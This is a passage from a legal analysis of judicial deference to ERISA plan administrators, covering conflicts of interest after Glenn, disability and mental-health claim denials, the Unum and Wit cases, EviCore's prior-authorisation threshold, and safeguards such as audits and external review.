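Reliance had made a decision, only 25 days late. The court's better argument is practical and comes from a 2019 opinion by Amy Coney Barrett, then a Seventh Circuit judge. Once the deadline passes, the claimant may sue, but she does not yet know the administrator's reasons. If a late decision could bring back deference, she would have to choose between waiting longer and preparing a case against reasons she had not seen.

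Some courts have been less strict. The Eighth Circuit has treated a procedural irregularity as one factor in deferential review, and the Ninth Circuit has excused trivial delays during a good-faith exchange of information. The Fourth Circuit found neither approach persuasive. It noted that the claim in the Eighth Circuit's case predated the current rules, which require disability plans to "strictly adhere" to the procedures. Those rules still excuse some minor violations, but Reliance alone had caused this delay.

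By contrast, one honest mistake about what the plan means does not end deference. The Supreme Court held this by five votes to three in *Conkright*. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought trust law let a judge take over after a trustee had abused its discretion. The case involved Xerox employees who had left the company, taken their pensions as lump sums, and later returned. The administrator had to subtract the earlier payments from their new pensions. It estimated how much the money would have earned had it stayed in the fund, and an appeals court found this reading of the plan unreasonable. The administrator then proposed another method, but the trial court refused to defer to it. The administrator gained little from the Supreme Court's ruling, because the appeals court rejected the second method too in 2013.

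*Cogdell* and *Conkright* are consistent if missing a deadline is a different kind of failure from deciding badly. The Fourth Circuit made this distinction by treating deadlines as limits on the administrator's power to decide and allowing leeway only within those limits. The same approach can apply to who makes the decision. One court has held that a plan that requires a medical director to decide does not permit an algorithm to do so.

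### What an administrator still has to explain

Deferential review can still be demanding, as the Sixth Circuit showed in *T.E. v. Anthem* on January 22, 2026. A boy with autism, anxiety and ADHD had become aggressive and suicidal, and his father placed him in a residential treatment centre. Anthem, the insurer administering the plan, approved the first 21 days. It then stopped coverage, saying the treatment was no longer "medically necessary", even though the centre was reporting continued anger and had again confined him to his dormitory for safety. Both sides accepted that deferential review applied.

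Anthem lost because of how it reached its decision. According to *Sixth Circuit Decries Anthem Residential Treatment Denial as Arbitrary and Capricious* (Sessions, 2026), the court found that Anthem never gave reasons for rejecting the views of three clinicians who had treated the boy. One of its reviewers quoted some parts of the medical notes and ignored others, and another read signs of continuing trouble as improvement. Anthem also gave no rational explanation for why treatment it had just been paying for was no longer necessary. An administrator need not give special weight to the views of a patient's own doctors, as the Supreme Court held in 2003, but it cannot simply ignore them.

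The judges said they were not medical specialists and, rather than award the father benefits, sent the claim back for Anthem to consider properly. Sessions, who represents claimants, sees the ruling as part of a trend towards closer scrutiny of denial letters, whatever the standard of review. *Miller*, decided a month later, suggests a limit to that trend. In that case the committee had interviewed witnesses and answered Miller's points in detail, and the court upheld its decision despite conflicting evidence. Courts reviewing deferentially examine the administrator's reasons more than its result, so a company could respond to *T.E.* by improving its letters without changing how well it decides claims.

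### After *Loper Bright*

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Firestone* deference looks similar, since courts accept an administrator's reasonable reading of an ambiguous plan. Wells points out that, oddly, courts may now defer less to the Labor Department on the meaning of ERISA than to a private insurer on a claim.

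*Loper Bright* makes *Firestone* look odd but doesn't show that it is wrong, because *Loper Bright* rested on a statute about how courts review federal agencies, while *Firestone* rests on trust law and on a power that the plan itself grants. Critics can reply that Congress never told courts to defer to insurers and that judges made the rule themselves. That is a reason for Congress or the Supreme Court to reconsider *Firestone*, but *Loper Bright* doesn't require them to. Wells would strengthen the rule by having the Labor Department encourage clear discretionary clauses and publish model wording for them. This might make lawsuits more predictable, but it wouldn't change who drafts the clause or who gains from it.

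Reliance tried to use *Loper Bright* against Cogdell, arguing that the Labor Department had no authority to dictate how courts review claims. One of the department's rules treats an appeal as denied "without the exercise of discretion" if the plan breaks the required procedures and the claimant goes to court. The trial judge rejected the argument in 2024 as late, improperly raised and wrong on the merits, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Court States ERISA Gives DOL "Exceedingly Broad" Rulemaking Authority in Disability Benefit Dispute*. The Fourth Circuit called *Loper Bright* "simply inapplicable", because *Firestone* and trust law led to the same result even without the rule.

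In 2026, two appeals courts extended deference to investment decisions. *Firestone* had covered only suits for benefits and expressly left other ERISA claims open. Groom Law Group reports that the Third Circuit, in *In re Quest Diagnostics*, deferred to a committee accused of keeping poor funds in a retirement savings plan, because the plan's investment policy gave the committee discretion. In *Rush v. GreatBanc*, the Seventh Circuit deferred to the trustee of an employee stock ownership plan, which was accused of approving too low a price for the sale of a company the plan owned. Groom expects the change to affect cases before trial too, because plaintiffs may now have to allege facts that make an abuse of discretion plausible.

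*Rush* limits this deference to trustees without an actual conflict of interest, and Groom expects plaintiffs to look for conflicts in order to avoid it. In benefit claims, a conflict doesn't rule out deference. MetLife had a conflict when it decided Wanda Glenn's claim, but the Supreme Court still applied deferential review.

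## How much a conflict counts against a decision

In *Firestone*, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh a conflict of interest as a "factor" in deciding whether an administrator had abused its discretion. It did not say how much weight to give the conflict, or whether a conflict could defeat a decision that otherwise looked reasonable. Appeals courts spent nearly twenty years developing their own approaches. *Discretionary Language, Conflicts of Interest, and Standard of Review*, a law journal article on disability plans, counted at least seven. Broadly, courts either made the administrator justify its decision, examined the decision more closely themselves, or ignored the conflict until the claimant proved that it had affected the decision.

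### The tests before *Glenn*

Fred Brown worked for a truck-rental company in Alabama. Blue Cross insured the company's health plan and decided the claims. In September 1987 Brown spent five days in a New Orleans hospital with a sinus condition, went home, and returned three days later for surgery. The plan covered emergencies automatically but required advance approval for other stays, and Brown had none. Blue Cross initially refused to pay for either stay. It later accepted the first as an emergency but still refused to pay for the second, which Brown said was a continuation of the first.

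In *Fred Brown v. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama, Inc* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit reversed a trial judge who had upheld an administrator's refusal of a claim because it had a rational basis. The appeals court shifted the burden of proof to administrators with a substantial conflict of interest. Under its test, the judge first decides whether the administrator's reading of the plan is wrong. If the reading is wrong but reasonable, an administrator without a conflict still wins, but one with a substantial conflict loses unless it proves that self-interest did not taint its reading. It can do this, for instance, by showing that the reading benefits the plan's members as a whole.

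The judges reasoned that a conflicted fiduciary may favour itself "consciously or unconsciously", and that courts are reluctant to investigate motives, so a claimant who had to prove motive would have little protection. They also noted that deference came from trust law, but an insurer pays claims from its own assets, not a trust. Blue Cross now had to explain why it counted a return to hospital after three days as a new admission, when another clause treated stays less than 90 days apart as a single confinement. The test was less strict on disputes of fact, and the court accepted that Blue Cross could believe hospital records made at the time over a letter that Brown's doctor wrote later.

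The Seventh Circuit took nearly the opposite view in 1998, presuming that an insurer was neutral unless the claimant produced specific evidence of actual bias. The court reasoned that a single payout is tiny compared with a large insurer's profits, and that an insurer does better in the long run by paying valid claims and keeping its good name. The Second Circuit also required evidence of influence, but its reason was that it thought *Firestone* required nothing more.

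The Third Circuit's *Maria Pinto v. Reliance Standard Life Insurance Company* (2000) reviewed these decisions and chose a sliding scale, under which a judge examines a decision more closely the more serious the conflict is. Pinto was an accounting clerk with a heart condition. Her doctor wrote that she needed a "sedentary life style". Reliance Standard, which both decided and paid claims, took this to mean that she could do sedentary work and stopped her benefits. One of its employees twice recommended restoring them, once because she thought the company had misunderstood the doctor. The company also relied on a lung specialist who had cleared Pinto only with respect to her lungs. The court sent the case back because a factfinder could conclude that Reliance had acted arbitrarily.

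Chief Judge Becker's opinion in *Pinto* answers the argument about reputation well. Lawsuits usually arise from close claims, and refusing those does little harm to an insurer's reputation. Pinto had already left her job, so few of her former colleagues would hear what happened to her. The argument about small payouts is even weaker, because an insurer that is slightly too strict saves money on thousands of claims.

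The choice of test mattered most when an insurer's reading of the plan was wrong but reasonable. In the Seventh Circuit, the claimant lost unless she could prove bias, while in the Eleventh, the insurer lost unless it could justify its decision. The Third Circuit used a sliding scale, so the result depended on how serious the judge thought the conflict was. It described its review as "deferential, but not absolutely deferential", without specifying how much a given conflict should reduce deference.

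### One factor, sometimes a tiebreaker

Part IV of Justice Breyer's opinion in *Glenn* replaced these tests in 2008. The U.S. Supreme Court kept deferential review for conflicted administrators, as trust law does for conflicted trustees. It was worried about the number of cases courts might face, and cited an estimate that 1.9 million people in ERISA plans had health claims denied each year, compared with the 257,507 civil cases that all federal courts received in 2007. It also declined to shift the burden of proof or create other special procedures. It said that conflicts vary too much for one procedure to suit them all, and that extra rules would add expense to a process many claimants already cannot afford.

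A judge considers the conflict along with everything else that bears on whether the administrator abused its discretion. Any factor can act as a "tiebreaker" when the others are closely balanced, and how close they have to be depends on how important that factor is. A serious conflict can therefore decide a case that is not especially close, while a slight one matters only when the other factors are almost even. The judge is weighing the reasons for and against finding an abuse of discretion, such as a missing report on one side and a careful explanation on the other, rather than the medical evidence itself.

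The conflict becomes more important, "perhaps of great importance", where circumstances suggest that it probably affected the decision. The Court gave the example of an insurer with a history of biased claims handling. The conflict can become less important, "perhaps to the vanishing point", if the administrator has worked to prevent bias and make accurate decisions, for instance by separating claims staff from people concerned with the firm's finances.

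Under this approach, the Court approved the Sixth Circuit's handling of Wanda Glenn's case. The record contained little about any effort by MetLife to keep its decisions accurate. The appeals court had given the conflict some weight, but apparently would not have overturned the denial on that basis alone. MetLife's change of position on whether Glenn could work suggested an unreasonable process. It also justified giving the conflict more weight, because MetLife gained financially from both positions. MetLife had also stressed the one medical report that favoured denial and failed to give its own experts all the evidence.

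The Court admitted that it had not supplied "a detailed set of instructions". It thought no formula could replace a judge's judgement. Lower courts still had to give up their old tests. The Eleventh Circuit stopped shifting the burden of proof, the Second Circuit stopped requiring proof that the conflict had influenced the decision, and the Third Circuit dropped the sliding scale.

### Roberts, Scalia and Kennedy

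Chief Justice Roberts called this a "kitchen-sink approach". He argued that if the mere existence of a conflict can add weight to other factors, judges will look harder at most ERISA denials, and administrators will lose the deference their plans gave them. He would have counted a conflict only where evidence showed it had motivated or affected the denial. MetLife's gain from refusing Glenn's claim was not such evidence, since an insurer gains from every refusal.

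Glenn still won under Roberts's test. He thought MetLife's failures in handling the evidence were an abuse of discretion in themselves, so an administrator with no money at stake would have lost too. Roberts saw "no logical reason" to give these failures extra weight because of the conflict.

Roberts was right that the majority's approach is hard to predict. A benefits lawyer writing at Health Plan Law agreed, and predicted that how closely courts reviewed decisions after *Glenn* would depend on the judge's temperament. But courts have a logical reason to consider the conflict. Suppose an administrator leaves a letter that supports the claim out of the file it sends to a doctor. If the administrator also pays claims, it would save money by omitting the letter, so a judge has more reason to suspect that the omission was deliberate, even if an accident remains the more likely explanation.

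Roberts's test would also be hard on claimants whose files show fewer signs of bias than Glenn's. The company holds most of the evidence of influence, and Becker had observed in *Pinto* that a "smoking gun" rarely surfaces. An examiner who favours the employer without realising it will not leave a record of that bias.

Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, called the majority's method "nothing but de novo review in sheep's clothing" and wanted to return to trust law. The Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of that law, describes four ways for a trustee to abuse discretion: acting dishonestly, acting from some other improper motive, failing to use judgement, or going beyond the bounds of reasonable judgement. Scalia argued that a conflict is relevant only to motive. It can help to prove that a trustee acted selfishly, but it cannot make a reasonable decision unreasonable.

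Scalia saw no evidence of an improper motive in Glenn's case, so in his view she could win only if the denial itself was unreasonable. He would have sent the case back for the Sixth Circuit to decide whether it was, without considering the conflict. He noted that ERISA fiduciaries do not always have to reconcile their findings with Social Security's, so Glenn might well have lost her best argument.

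His reading of the Restatement is careful. The Restatement lists a conflict among the circumstances that may matter, but when it discusses the kinds of abuse one by one, it mentions conflicts only under motive. The list supports the majority, as does another passage that calls for "careful scrutiny" of trustees whose conflicts the settlor approved.

Scalia's practical argument is less convincing. He said that a trustee with two reasonable options could normally choose either, but one with a conflict would have to choose whichever looked less selfish, even if the other was better for the beneficiary. This could happen with a trust's investments, but in a disability claim the option that looks less selfish is to pay the claimant, which isn't worse for her.

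A judge who defers to an administrator relies on it for things the judge cannot easily check, such as whether its staff weighed the reports honestly and whether the file is complete. The administrator's interests affect how far a judge should rely on it for those things, even though who makes a decision does not change whether it is reasonable. This is the best defence of the majority, and it supports looking harder at how a conflicted administrator reached its decision more than second-guessing the result.

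Justice Anthony Kennedy accepted the majority's framework, bringing its support to six justices, but he thought the Court had applied it unfairly. Under the framework, safeguards can make a conflict vanish. The Court had never said before that evidence of safeguards mattered, so Kennedy thought MetLife should have had a chance to prove that it had some. He would have sent the case back for that purpose, and Glenn would have had to wait for a new decision that she might have won or lost.

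This is a fair complaint about procedure, because *Firestone* had warned administrators in 1989 that a conflict would count against them but had not described what would count in their favour. A second hearing would have been pointless only if Roberts was right that the denial failed with or without the conflict. Kennedy remarked that if the majority agreed with Roberts, most of its opinion was unnecessary. The majority never said whether Glenn would have won if MetLife had been neutral, even though the case is the leading one on how much a conflict counts.

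### Outside doctors as a warning sign and as a safeguard

Leo Noga, a financial adviser at Fulton Financial, stopped working in 2015 because nerve and muscle disease made it hard for him to stand, walk and drive. Reliance Standard, the insurer from *Pinto*, approved his disability claim. Over the next two years, four of its nurses reviewed his records a total of six times and always found that he still qualified. In October 2017, less than a month after the latest review and with no new medical information, Reliance asked for an independent examination. It used an outside vendor to find the doctor. The doctor agreed that Noga's impairment was permanent but thought he was exaggerating and could work, and Reliance stopped his benefits.

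Noga appealed within the company. Another nurse supported him, and on March 22, 2018 the analyst in charge restored his benefits. The next day the same analyst asked for two more opinions. The vendor found two doctors who read the file without examining Noga. One, a hormone specialist, said only that nothing within the doctor's own specialty kept Noga from working. Reliance stopped the benefits again in May.

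In *Leo Noga v. Fulton Financial Corporation Employee Benefit Plan* (2021), the Third Circuit ordered Reliance to pay. It held that an irregularity in handling a claim matters more the more closely it aligns with the administrator's financial interest. Both of Reliance's unusual requests had led directly to a refusal, and without the three outside reports the evidence favoured Noga. The judges concluded that the conflict had "actually infected" the decision, so Noga might also have won under Roberts's test.

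Judges should use this idea of alignment with some care. Only people whose claims fail go to court, so the mistakes that judges see will nearly always have saved the company money, even if the administrator is honest and also makes mistakes in favour of claimants. Noga's file contained better evidence of bias. Reliance accepted the examining doctor's unfavourable report without asking for another, but when the nurse on his appeal supported him, it wanted more opinions a day later. A company that seeks opinions only until it gets the cheaper answer is biased even if every doctor is honest.

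Steven Bernitz had a weaker case. He was a senior vice president at Synta Pharmaceuticals until chronic back pain made him stop working in 2014. The insurer USAble Life paid him benefits for about five years, and its reviewing doctor wrote in 2017 that Bernitz could not work full time. By 2019 Bernitz had lost about 70 pounds, was exercising with a trainer and had been on safari in Africa. Investigators hired to watch him reported that he moved without visible discomfort. The reviewing doctor changed his mind, and USAble stopped the benefits in December 2019. The Social Security agency had also refused him benefits.

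Bernitz disputed some of this. One of his doctors explained that the pickleball in his records amounted to a few lessons and one failed attempt to play again. In *Steven Bernitz v. USAble Life* (2025), the First Circuit accepted that the file of some 8,000 pages allowed conflicting conclusions. The court upheld the refusal because USAble had given reasons and had substantial evidence for them. It gave the conflict little weight because outside vendors had chosen doctors to review the records, a separate unit had handled the appeal, and USAble had kept paying Bernitz during the appeal while reserving its right to dispute the claim.

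Using a vendor helped USAble in the First Circuit, but the Third Circuit had warned in *Noga* that a vendor might make a conflict worse. Noga's file contained nothing about how the vendor picked its doctors, how often it used the same ones, what it paid them, or the terms on which Reliance had hired it. The First Circuit did not discuss these questions. A vendor stops the insurer from choosing a particular doctor for a particular claim, but the insurer still chooses the vendor. A judge who doesn't know what the insurer rewards cannot tell whether the arrangement reduces bias or only hides it.

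USAble would probably have won anyway. Its doctor changed his opinion after receiving new information about Bernitz, while Reliance changed its position on Noga without any. A court could see that difference without knowing anything about either company's safeguards.

### When no evidence means no weight

The Ninth Circuit's *R. R.; E. R. v. California Physicians’ Service* (2026) came closer to the rule that Roberts had wanted. R.R.'s son, E.R., had stayed at a residential mental-health centre called Innercept. Blue Shield of California, which both decided and paid claims under R.R.'s plan, refused to cover the stay, saying it was not medically necessary. The family had not raised the conflict of interest in the trial court or on appeal, so the judges could have treated the point as forfeited, but they chose to consider it.

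The judges first said that the conflict made them more sceptical. They then required the family to produce evidence that it had affected the decision, such as a history of bias or a reviewing doctor who depended financially on Blue Shield. The family had offered none, and Blue Shield had paid for an independent doctor's review. The judges therefore concluded that the conflict had "no effect on our analysis" and ruled for Blue Shield.

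Judge Richard Paez dissented. He wrote that under Ninth Circuit precedent, a court always considers the conflict of an administrator that pays claims, even without "smoking gun" evidence, and gives it more weight if the administrator disregards reliable evidence. Four professionals who had treated E.R. for years had written that he needed residential care. In its letters, Blue Shield suggested a less intensive programme without acknowledging that E.R. had already tried one, which discharged him on his third day because it could not accommodate him. Paez would have given the conflict some weight and ruled for the family, or at least sent the case back.

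The majority relied on Innercept's records from E.R.'s stay, which were more recent than his doctors' direct knowledge of him. It read the records as showing almost unanimously that he did not meet the criteria. Paez replied that the majority had focused on whether E.R. was dangerous, although another criterion required only serious trouble in daily life.

On the conflict, Paez seems to have the better reading of *Glenn*. The Supreme Court allowed safeguards to reduce a conflict's weight to nothing, but it did not say a claimant's silence could. The record in Glenn's own case contained little about MetLife's safeguards, and the conflict still counted. The family's failure to raise the issue is a reason to hold the issue forfeited, but it is not evidence that Blue Shield was impartial. An independent doctor's opinion, however honest, also does not explain why the company did not address the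 failed treatment. A court could have objected to that omission without mentioning the conflict, as the Sixth Circuit did in *T.E.* five days earlier.

Like most of the Ninth Circuit's recent rulings on the subject, *R.R.* sets no precedent. In *Jeffery Wallace v. Hartford Life and Accident Insurance Company* (April 2026), the court gave a conflict "little weight" because the insurer had arranged independent examinations and answered the claimant's criticisms. This is a more natural use of *Glenn*, since the court relied on what the insurer had done rather than on what the claimant had failed to prove.

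### Getting evidence of influence

A claimant who has to show that the conflict influenced the decision needs information that the company holds. In most lawsuits she could use discovery, the stage at which each side can make the other hand over documents and answer questions. In ERISA cases with deferential review, the judge normally considers only the administrative record, meaning the plan documents, the claim file and the final decision. The claim file covers only one claim, so it is unlikely to contain the company's bonus rules or the number of times a particular doctor has recommended refusal.

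The Third Circuit makes an exception for evidence about whether a conflict exists and how serious it is. The claimant may not know about a conflict, and the administrator has no financial reason to reveal it. Either side can use the exception, but not to add medical evidence or to explain afterwards why the company handled a claim strangely. Reliance tried to give such an explanation in *Noga*. Its analyst swore that he had asked for the extra opinions because the company does not rely on a nurse for a second opinion once an independent doctor has reviewed a claim. The court refused to consider this explanation because he could have written it in the file at the time. He also swore that the software had not let him delete his note restoring Noga's benefits.

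A claimant may be allowed to use evidence from outside the record but have no way to get it. In the Ninth Circuit, a trial judge may look beyond the record when weighing a conflict but does not have to. *Glenn* set no rule on discovery, and courts have differed since. According to the law firm GRSM, courts in the Sixth Circuit used to require "more than a mere allegation of bias" before allowing any discovery. After *Glenn*, they accepted that an insurer that both decides claims and pays them has a conflict as a matter of law. Courts in the Second Circuit were somewhat more permissive, but still thought that extensive discovery would frustrate ERISA's aim of avoiding complicated proceedings.

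Requiring evidence of bias before allowing discovery is circular when the insurer holds the evidence. Cost is a real objection, since a broad search through an insurer's records could cost more than the disputed benefit, but a few narrow questions about how a reviewer is paid and how often the reviewer's reports favour refusal would avoid most of that cost. Claimants in the recent cases did not always ask these questions. Noga sought no information about the vendor, and won because Reliance's reversals were visible in his own file. A claimant whose file contains less evidence of bias needs discovery much more.

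### Did *Glenn* change who wins?

No published study appears to have compared how often claimants won before and after *Glenn*. The closest is *ERISA Benefits Litigation* (2012), for which Sean Anderson, a benefits law specialist at the University of Illinois, examined hundreds of federal case files from 2006 to 2010. *Glenn* was decided during that period, but the University of Illinois News Bureau's article on the study, *Long-term disability claims dominate benefits litigation, study says*, reports no such comparison.

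Anderson found that long-term disability claims made up over 60 per cent of the benefits cases, although only 31 per cent of private-industry workers had that cover. Claimants alleged a conflict of interest more often in disability cases than in others, and disability cases were more likely to settle. But across all types of benefit, cases with such an allegation were less likely to settle, and Anderson could not say why. Claimants may raise the conflict mainly in hard-fought cases, or the allegation may make insurers less willing to compromise, but his figures don't show which.

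Settlements would complicate any attempt to measure *Glenn*'s effect. Lex Machina, a company that analyses court data, classed 82 per cent of claim-denial cases as likely settlements in a report on litigation from 2016 to 2018. Published opinions therefore come from a small and unusual minority of cases. If *Glenn* made insurers more willing to settle strong claims, the share of claimants who win in court could stay the same, or even fall, while claimants as a group did better.

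## Bias in rules and incentives, and the safeguards against it

A judge reviewing a denied claim normally sees only that claim's file, which cannot reveal some kinds of bias. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 borderline disability claims in a year, and a careful examiner with no stake in them would approve 500. The insurer tells its staff that payouts are too high, and they approve only 400. Every file contains evidence on both sides, so a court that defers to the administrator could uphold all 600 denials. A hundred people have lost benefits because of the insurer's finances, and nobody can identify them.

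De novo review would help the claimants who sued, but the pressure on staff would continue. Someone can detect that pressure only by comparing many claims or by learning how the company set its targets, wrote its guidelines and configured its software.

### Unum's reopened claims

UnumProvident, now called Unum, was the largest disability insurer in the country when a group of state regulators examined how it handled claims. Insurance Journal's *Multi-State, $120M Agreement with UnumProvident Requires Reassessing Claims Back to 1997* (2004) lists the practices that concerned them, beginning with "excessive reliance on in-house medical staff" to support denials. In November 2004 the company settled with the Labor Department and the four states leading the examination. According to Insurance Journal's *Multistate UnumProvident Settlement Approved* (2004), it had to pay a $15 million fine and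 reconsider about 200,000 claims, with a further $145 million fine if it broke the terms.

Unum wrote to about 291,000 claimants, and more than 79,000 chose to take part in the reassessment, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Disability Insurer Completes Claims Reassessment Process* (2008). ThinkAdvisor also reports that Unum reversed its decisions, in whole or in part, on about 42 per cent of the claims it reassessed. Claims Journal (2008) puts the additional benefits at $676 million.

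These figures do not show that 42 per cent of all Unum's denials were wrong, because people with strong claims had more reason to take part and some may have sent new evidence. Still, honest disagreement over close cases is unlikely to explain why Unum changed so many of its own decisions once regulators were watching.

Langbein used the scandal to argue that federal courts had misunderstood their role in reviewing denials. The Ninth Circuit later wrote that Unum had repeatedly denied claims it knew to be valid and that, according to internal memos, its senior officers had relied on deferential review to avoid detection. The court also blamed Unum for the spread of state bans on discretionary clauses. Those bans give claimants a better chance in court, but Unum's pattern of denials came to light because regulators could examine its practices as a whole.

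### What survived of *Wit*

United Behavioral Health (UBH) administers mental-health and addiction benefits. Many of its plans covered treatment only if it was consistent with generally accepted standards of care, and UBH wrote guidelines to apply that condition. Patients brought a class action over the guidelines in 2014.

Judge Joseph Spero, of the federal trial court in Northern California, ruled for them in 2019. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Rules United Behavioral Health Breached Fiduciary Duties* reports that he found that clinicians helped draft the guidelines but that representatives of UBH's finance and affordability committees had the final say. He drew a strong inference that the company's financial interests had interfered with the process.

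The guidelines focused on treating crises and neglected the underlying illness. They also called for moving patients to less intensive care whenever that was safe, even if it was likely to be less effective. Accepted standards required the less intensive care to be just as effective. A reviewer who applied these guidelines faithfully, without considering money, would still have refused to approve treatment that accepted standards supported.

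Spero ordered UBH to reprocess about 67,000 claims from some 50,000 patients, according to The Kennedy Forum, an advocacy group that supported the patients. The Ninth Circuit then issued three opinions. The last, *Wit v. United Behavioral Health* (2023), let the patients pursue their claim for breach of fiduciary duty as a class but reversed the judgment on denied benefits. The plans made accepted standards one condition of coverage but did not promise to cover everything that met them, so UBH's guidelines did not have to match those standards exactly.

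In 2024 the Ninth Circuit directed Spero to comply with its rulings, and by August 2025 reprocessing was no longer a possible remedy. According to Wille's *United Behavioral Health Patients' Coverage Fight Not Dead Yet*, Spero thought the patients could no longer argue that UBH had failed to follow the plans' terms, but could still argue that it had adopted the guidelines disloyally and carelessly.

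They won on that argument. In his *Amended Remedies Order* of February 3 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Spero declared the guidelines "irreparably tainted" by disloyalty and lack of care. He also found that UBH had knowingly made false statements about the guidelines to Connecticut regulators. The order permanently bars UBH from using the old guidelines to apply the accepted-standards condition in ERISA plans. For five years, any new criteria it adopts for that purpose must accurately reflect accepted standards.

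An administrator can therefore choose a permissible reading of a plan for a disloyal reason. Justice Scalia had looked for an improper motive in *Glenn* and seen none, but Spero found one in how UBH made its rules. A court can ban a tainted guideline, but it may not know which patients to pay, because a patient whom UBH refused under that guideline might also have lost under a sound one. In June 2026, the patients' lawyers asked for up to $33 million in fees and expenses, according to Law360's *Wit et al v. UnitedHealthcare Insurance Company et al*.

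The ruling may still deter other administrators. In an *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss or Strike* (2025), the same trial court allowed another suit against UBH to proceed. The patients in that suit allege that UBH deliberately designed policies to reduce the number and value of claims it would approve.

### EviCore's adjustable threshold

A number in software can have a similar effect to a guideline. EviCore, which the insurer Cigna owns, handles *prior authorisation*, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before the patient has it. It works for insurers that cover about 100 million people. In 2024 ProPublica, reporting with the Capitol Forum, described an EviCore algorithm that some insiders call "the dial". The algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval and automatically approves those above a threshold. The rest go to nurses and doctors, though only a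 doctor can issue a final denial.

Five former employees said that EviCore could adjust the algorithm to send more requests for review. With the threshold at 75 per cent, a request that scores 80 is approved automatically. With the threshold at 95, the same request goes to a reviewer, who may refuse it. Former employees said that the company made such changes when it was not saving clients enough to justify its contracts, sometimes without telling the clients. When doctors or employers complained about denials, it could lower the threshold.

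Some clients pay EviCore a flat rate. Under other contracts, EviCore takes on the cost of the claims. If an insurer has been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore holds the cost below that, EviCore keeps the difference or shares it with the insurer. Under these contracts, EviCore has the same conflict as MetLife, because it both decides claims and pays them.

Cigna replied that EviCore uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care", and that its reviews improve care and reduce waste. EviCore said that it bases decisions solely on its medical guidelines and interprets them the same way for every client. Even if all of this is true, the threshold still matters. Sending a request to a doctor may prevent an unnecessary scan. But the algorithm never denies requests, so the doctor's review cannot correct a wrongful denial by the algorithm and can only add the risk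 of one.

That risk may be worth taking. Insurers point to studies that found 20 to 45 per cent of some treatments wasteful or ineffective, and a higher threshold should catch more of these. An impartial administrator would weigh the unnecessary scans it prevented against the necessary ones it refused or delayed. An administrator that raises the threshold to make its contract look worthwhile brings its own interest into every decision near that threshold. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standard, though he was troubled by contracts that pay EviCore for reducing claims.

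Most of ProPublica's sources were anonymous, and its article does not establish that the dial changed any particular patient's treatment. The article describes Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old maintenance worker in Ohio. EviCore twice refused to approve a catheter examination of his heart, and he died of cardiac arrest in March 2022. Of the four cardiology experts ProPublica consulted, three thought the examination was appropriate and one would have preferred the stress test that EviCore later approved. A deferential court could easily uphold a denial when experts disagree like this. The medical file would not show whether the request would have been approved automatically under a different threshold.

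### Walls and audits

The safeguards that *Glenn* rewards include separating claims staff from finance and penalising inaccurate decisions whichever side they favour.

Separating examiners from finance staff stops a finance manager from asking an examiner to reconsider an expensive claim. It does not help if finance has already approved the guideline the examiner must apply, as happened at UBH. Cigna told ProPublica that the EviCore teams that develop algorithms and deal with clients "operate separately" from the reviewers, to prevent conflicts of interest. This protects reviewers from pressure over individual cases, but it does not separate the people who set the threshold from those who handle sales contracts.

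A better wall would also keep finance staff away from the people who set the guidelines and thresholds. The company could still control its costs, because under *Pegram* the design of a plan's benefits is a business decision. But it would have to write any limit on benefits into the plan, where employers and employees can at least read it, rather than present it as medical opinion.

Audits can also bias examiners. If an insurer checks only the claims it paid, it will find only overpayments, and examiners will learn that they get into trouble only for being too generous. The insurer also has to check denials, including those nobody appealed, and treat a wrongful denial as seriously as a wrongful payment.

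Auditors also need to check decisions against the right standard. If they had checked UBH's denials against UBH's own guidelines, they would have found many of the denials accurate. eCFR's *Claims procedure*, which sets federal rules for benefit plans, requires safeguards "to ensure and to verify" that decisions follow the governing plan documents. The plan documents are a better standard because UBH's guidelines were not terms of the plans. The rules also call for consistent treatment of similar claimants where appropriate, but a guideline that is too strict with everyone meets that requirement.

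### Pay, hiring and a second look

The same rules bar disability plans from making hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal decisions based on how likely someone is to support a denial. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) contains a matching rule for most health plans. Bolton's *DOL Issues Final Regulations on Disability Claims* (2016) gives two examples of what the disability rule prohibits. A plan cannot pay an examiner a bonus based on the number of denials, and it cannot choose a medical expert because of the expert's reputation for particular outcomes in contested cases.

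The ban removes the crudest incentives, but it concerns decisions about "any individual", such as an examiner or a medical expert. It does not clearly cover a contract like EviCore's, which rewards a company, or a staff bonus that depends on the whole company's profits. A claimant could still argue that such a contract violates the broader requirement that the people who decide be independent and impartial.

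Production quotas are harder still to classify. Gail Miller, a former EviCore doctor, said that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. A quota like that rewards approvals and denials equally, but it leaves a doctor little time to notice that a patient is an exception to the guideline.

When a claimant appeals within a health or disability plan, the reviewer cannot be the person who made the first decision or that person's subordinate. The reviewer must give the first decision no weight. If the case involves medical judgement, the reviewer must also consult a health professional who did not advise on the original denial. Claimants are entitled to this fresh internal review even where a court would later defer to the result.

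A second reviewer can catch a missing letter or a misread scan without having to admit a personal mistake. However, the reviewer may work for the same company and apply the same guidelines, and this rule does not stop the first examiner's boss from deciding the appeal.

When a disability plan denies a claim, it must now also explain why it disagrees with the claimant's own doctors and with any Social Security finding she submitted. Wanda Glenn never received such an explanation. The plan must provide the internal guidelines it relied on or state that it has none. A savings target would probably not count as a guideline, so the claimant might never learn of it.

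### Review by somebody outside the company

External review takes the decision away from the company. Debra Moran's health maintenance organisation, Rush Prudential, refused to pay for her shoulder surgery. Illinois law required such organisations to submit disputes over medical necessity to an independent doctor and to pay if the doctor sided with the patient. The doctor sided with Moran, but Rush argued that ERISA overrode the Illinois law. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four in *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), because the law regulated insurance.

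*Rush* left states free to impose external review on insurers, but it did not help employees in self-funded plans. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended external review to most health plans, both insured and self-funded. Where a state runs the process, the state or an independent body assigns the reviewer at random or by rotation. The insurer pays for the review and must accept the decision.

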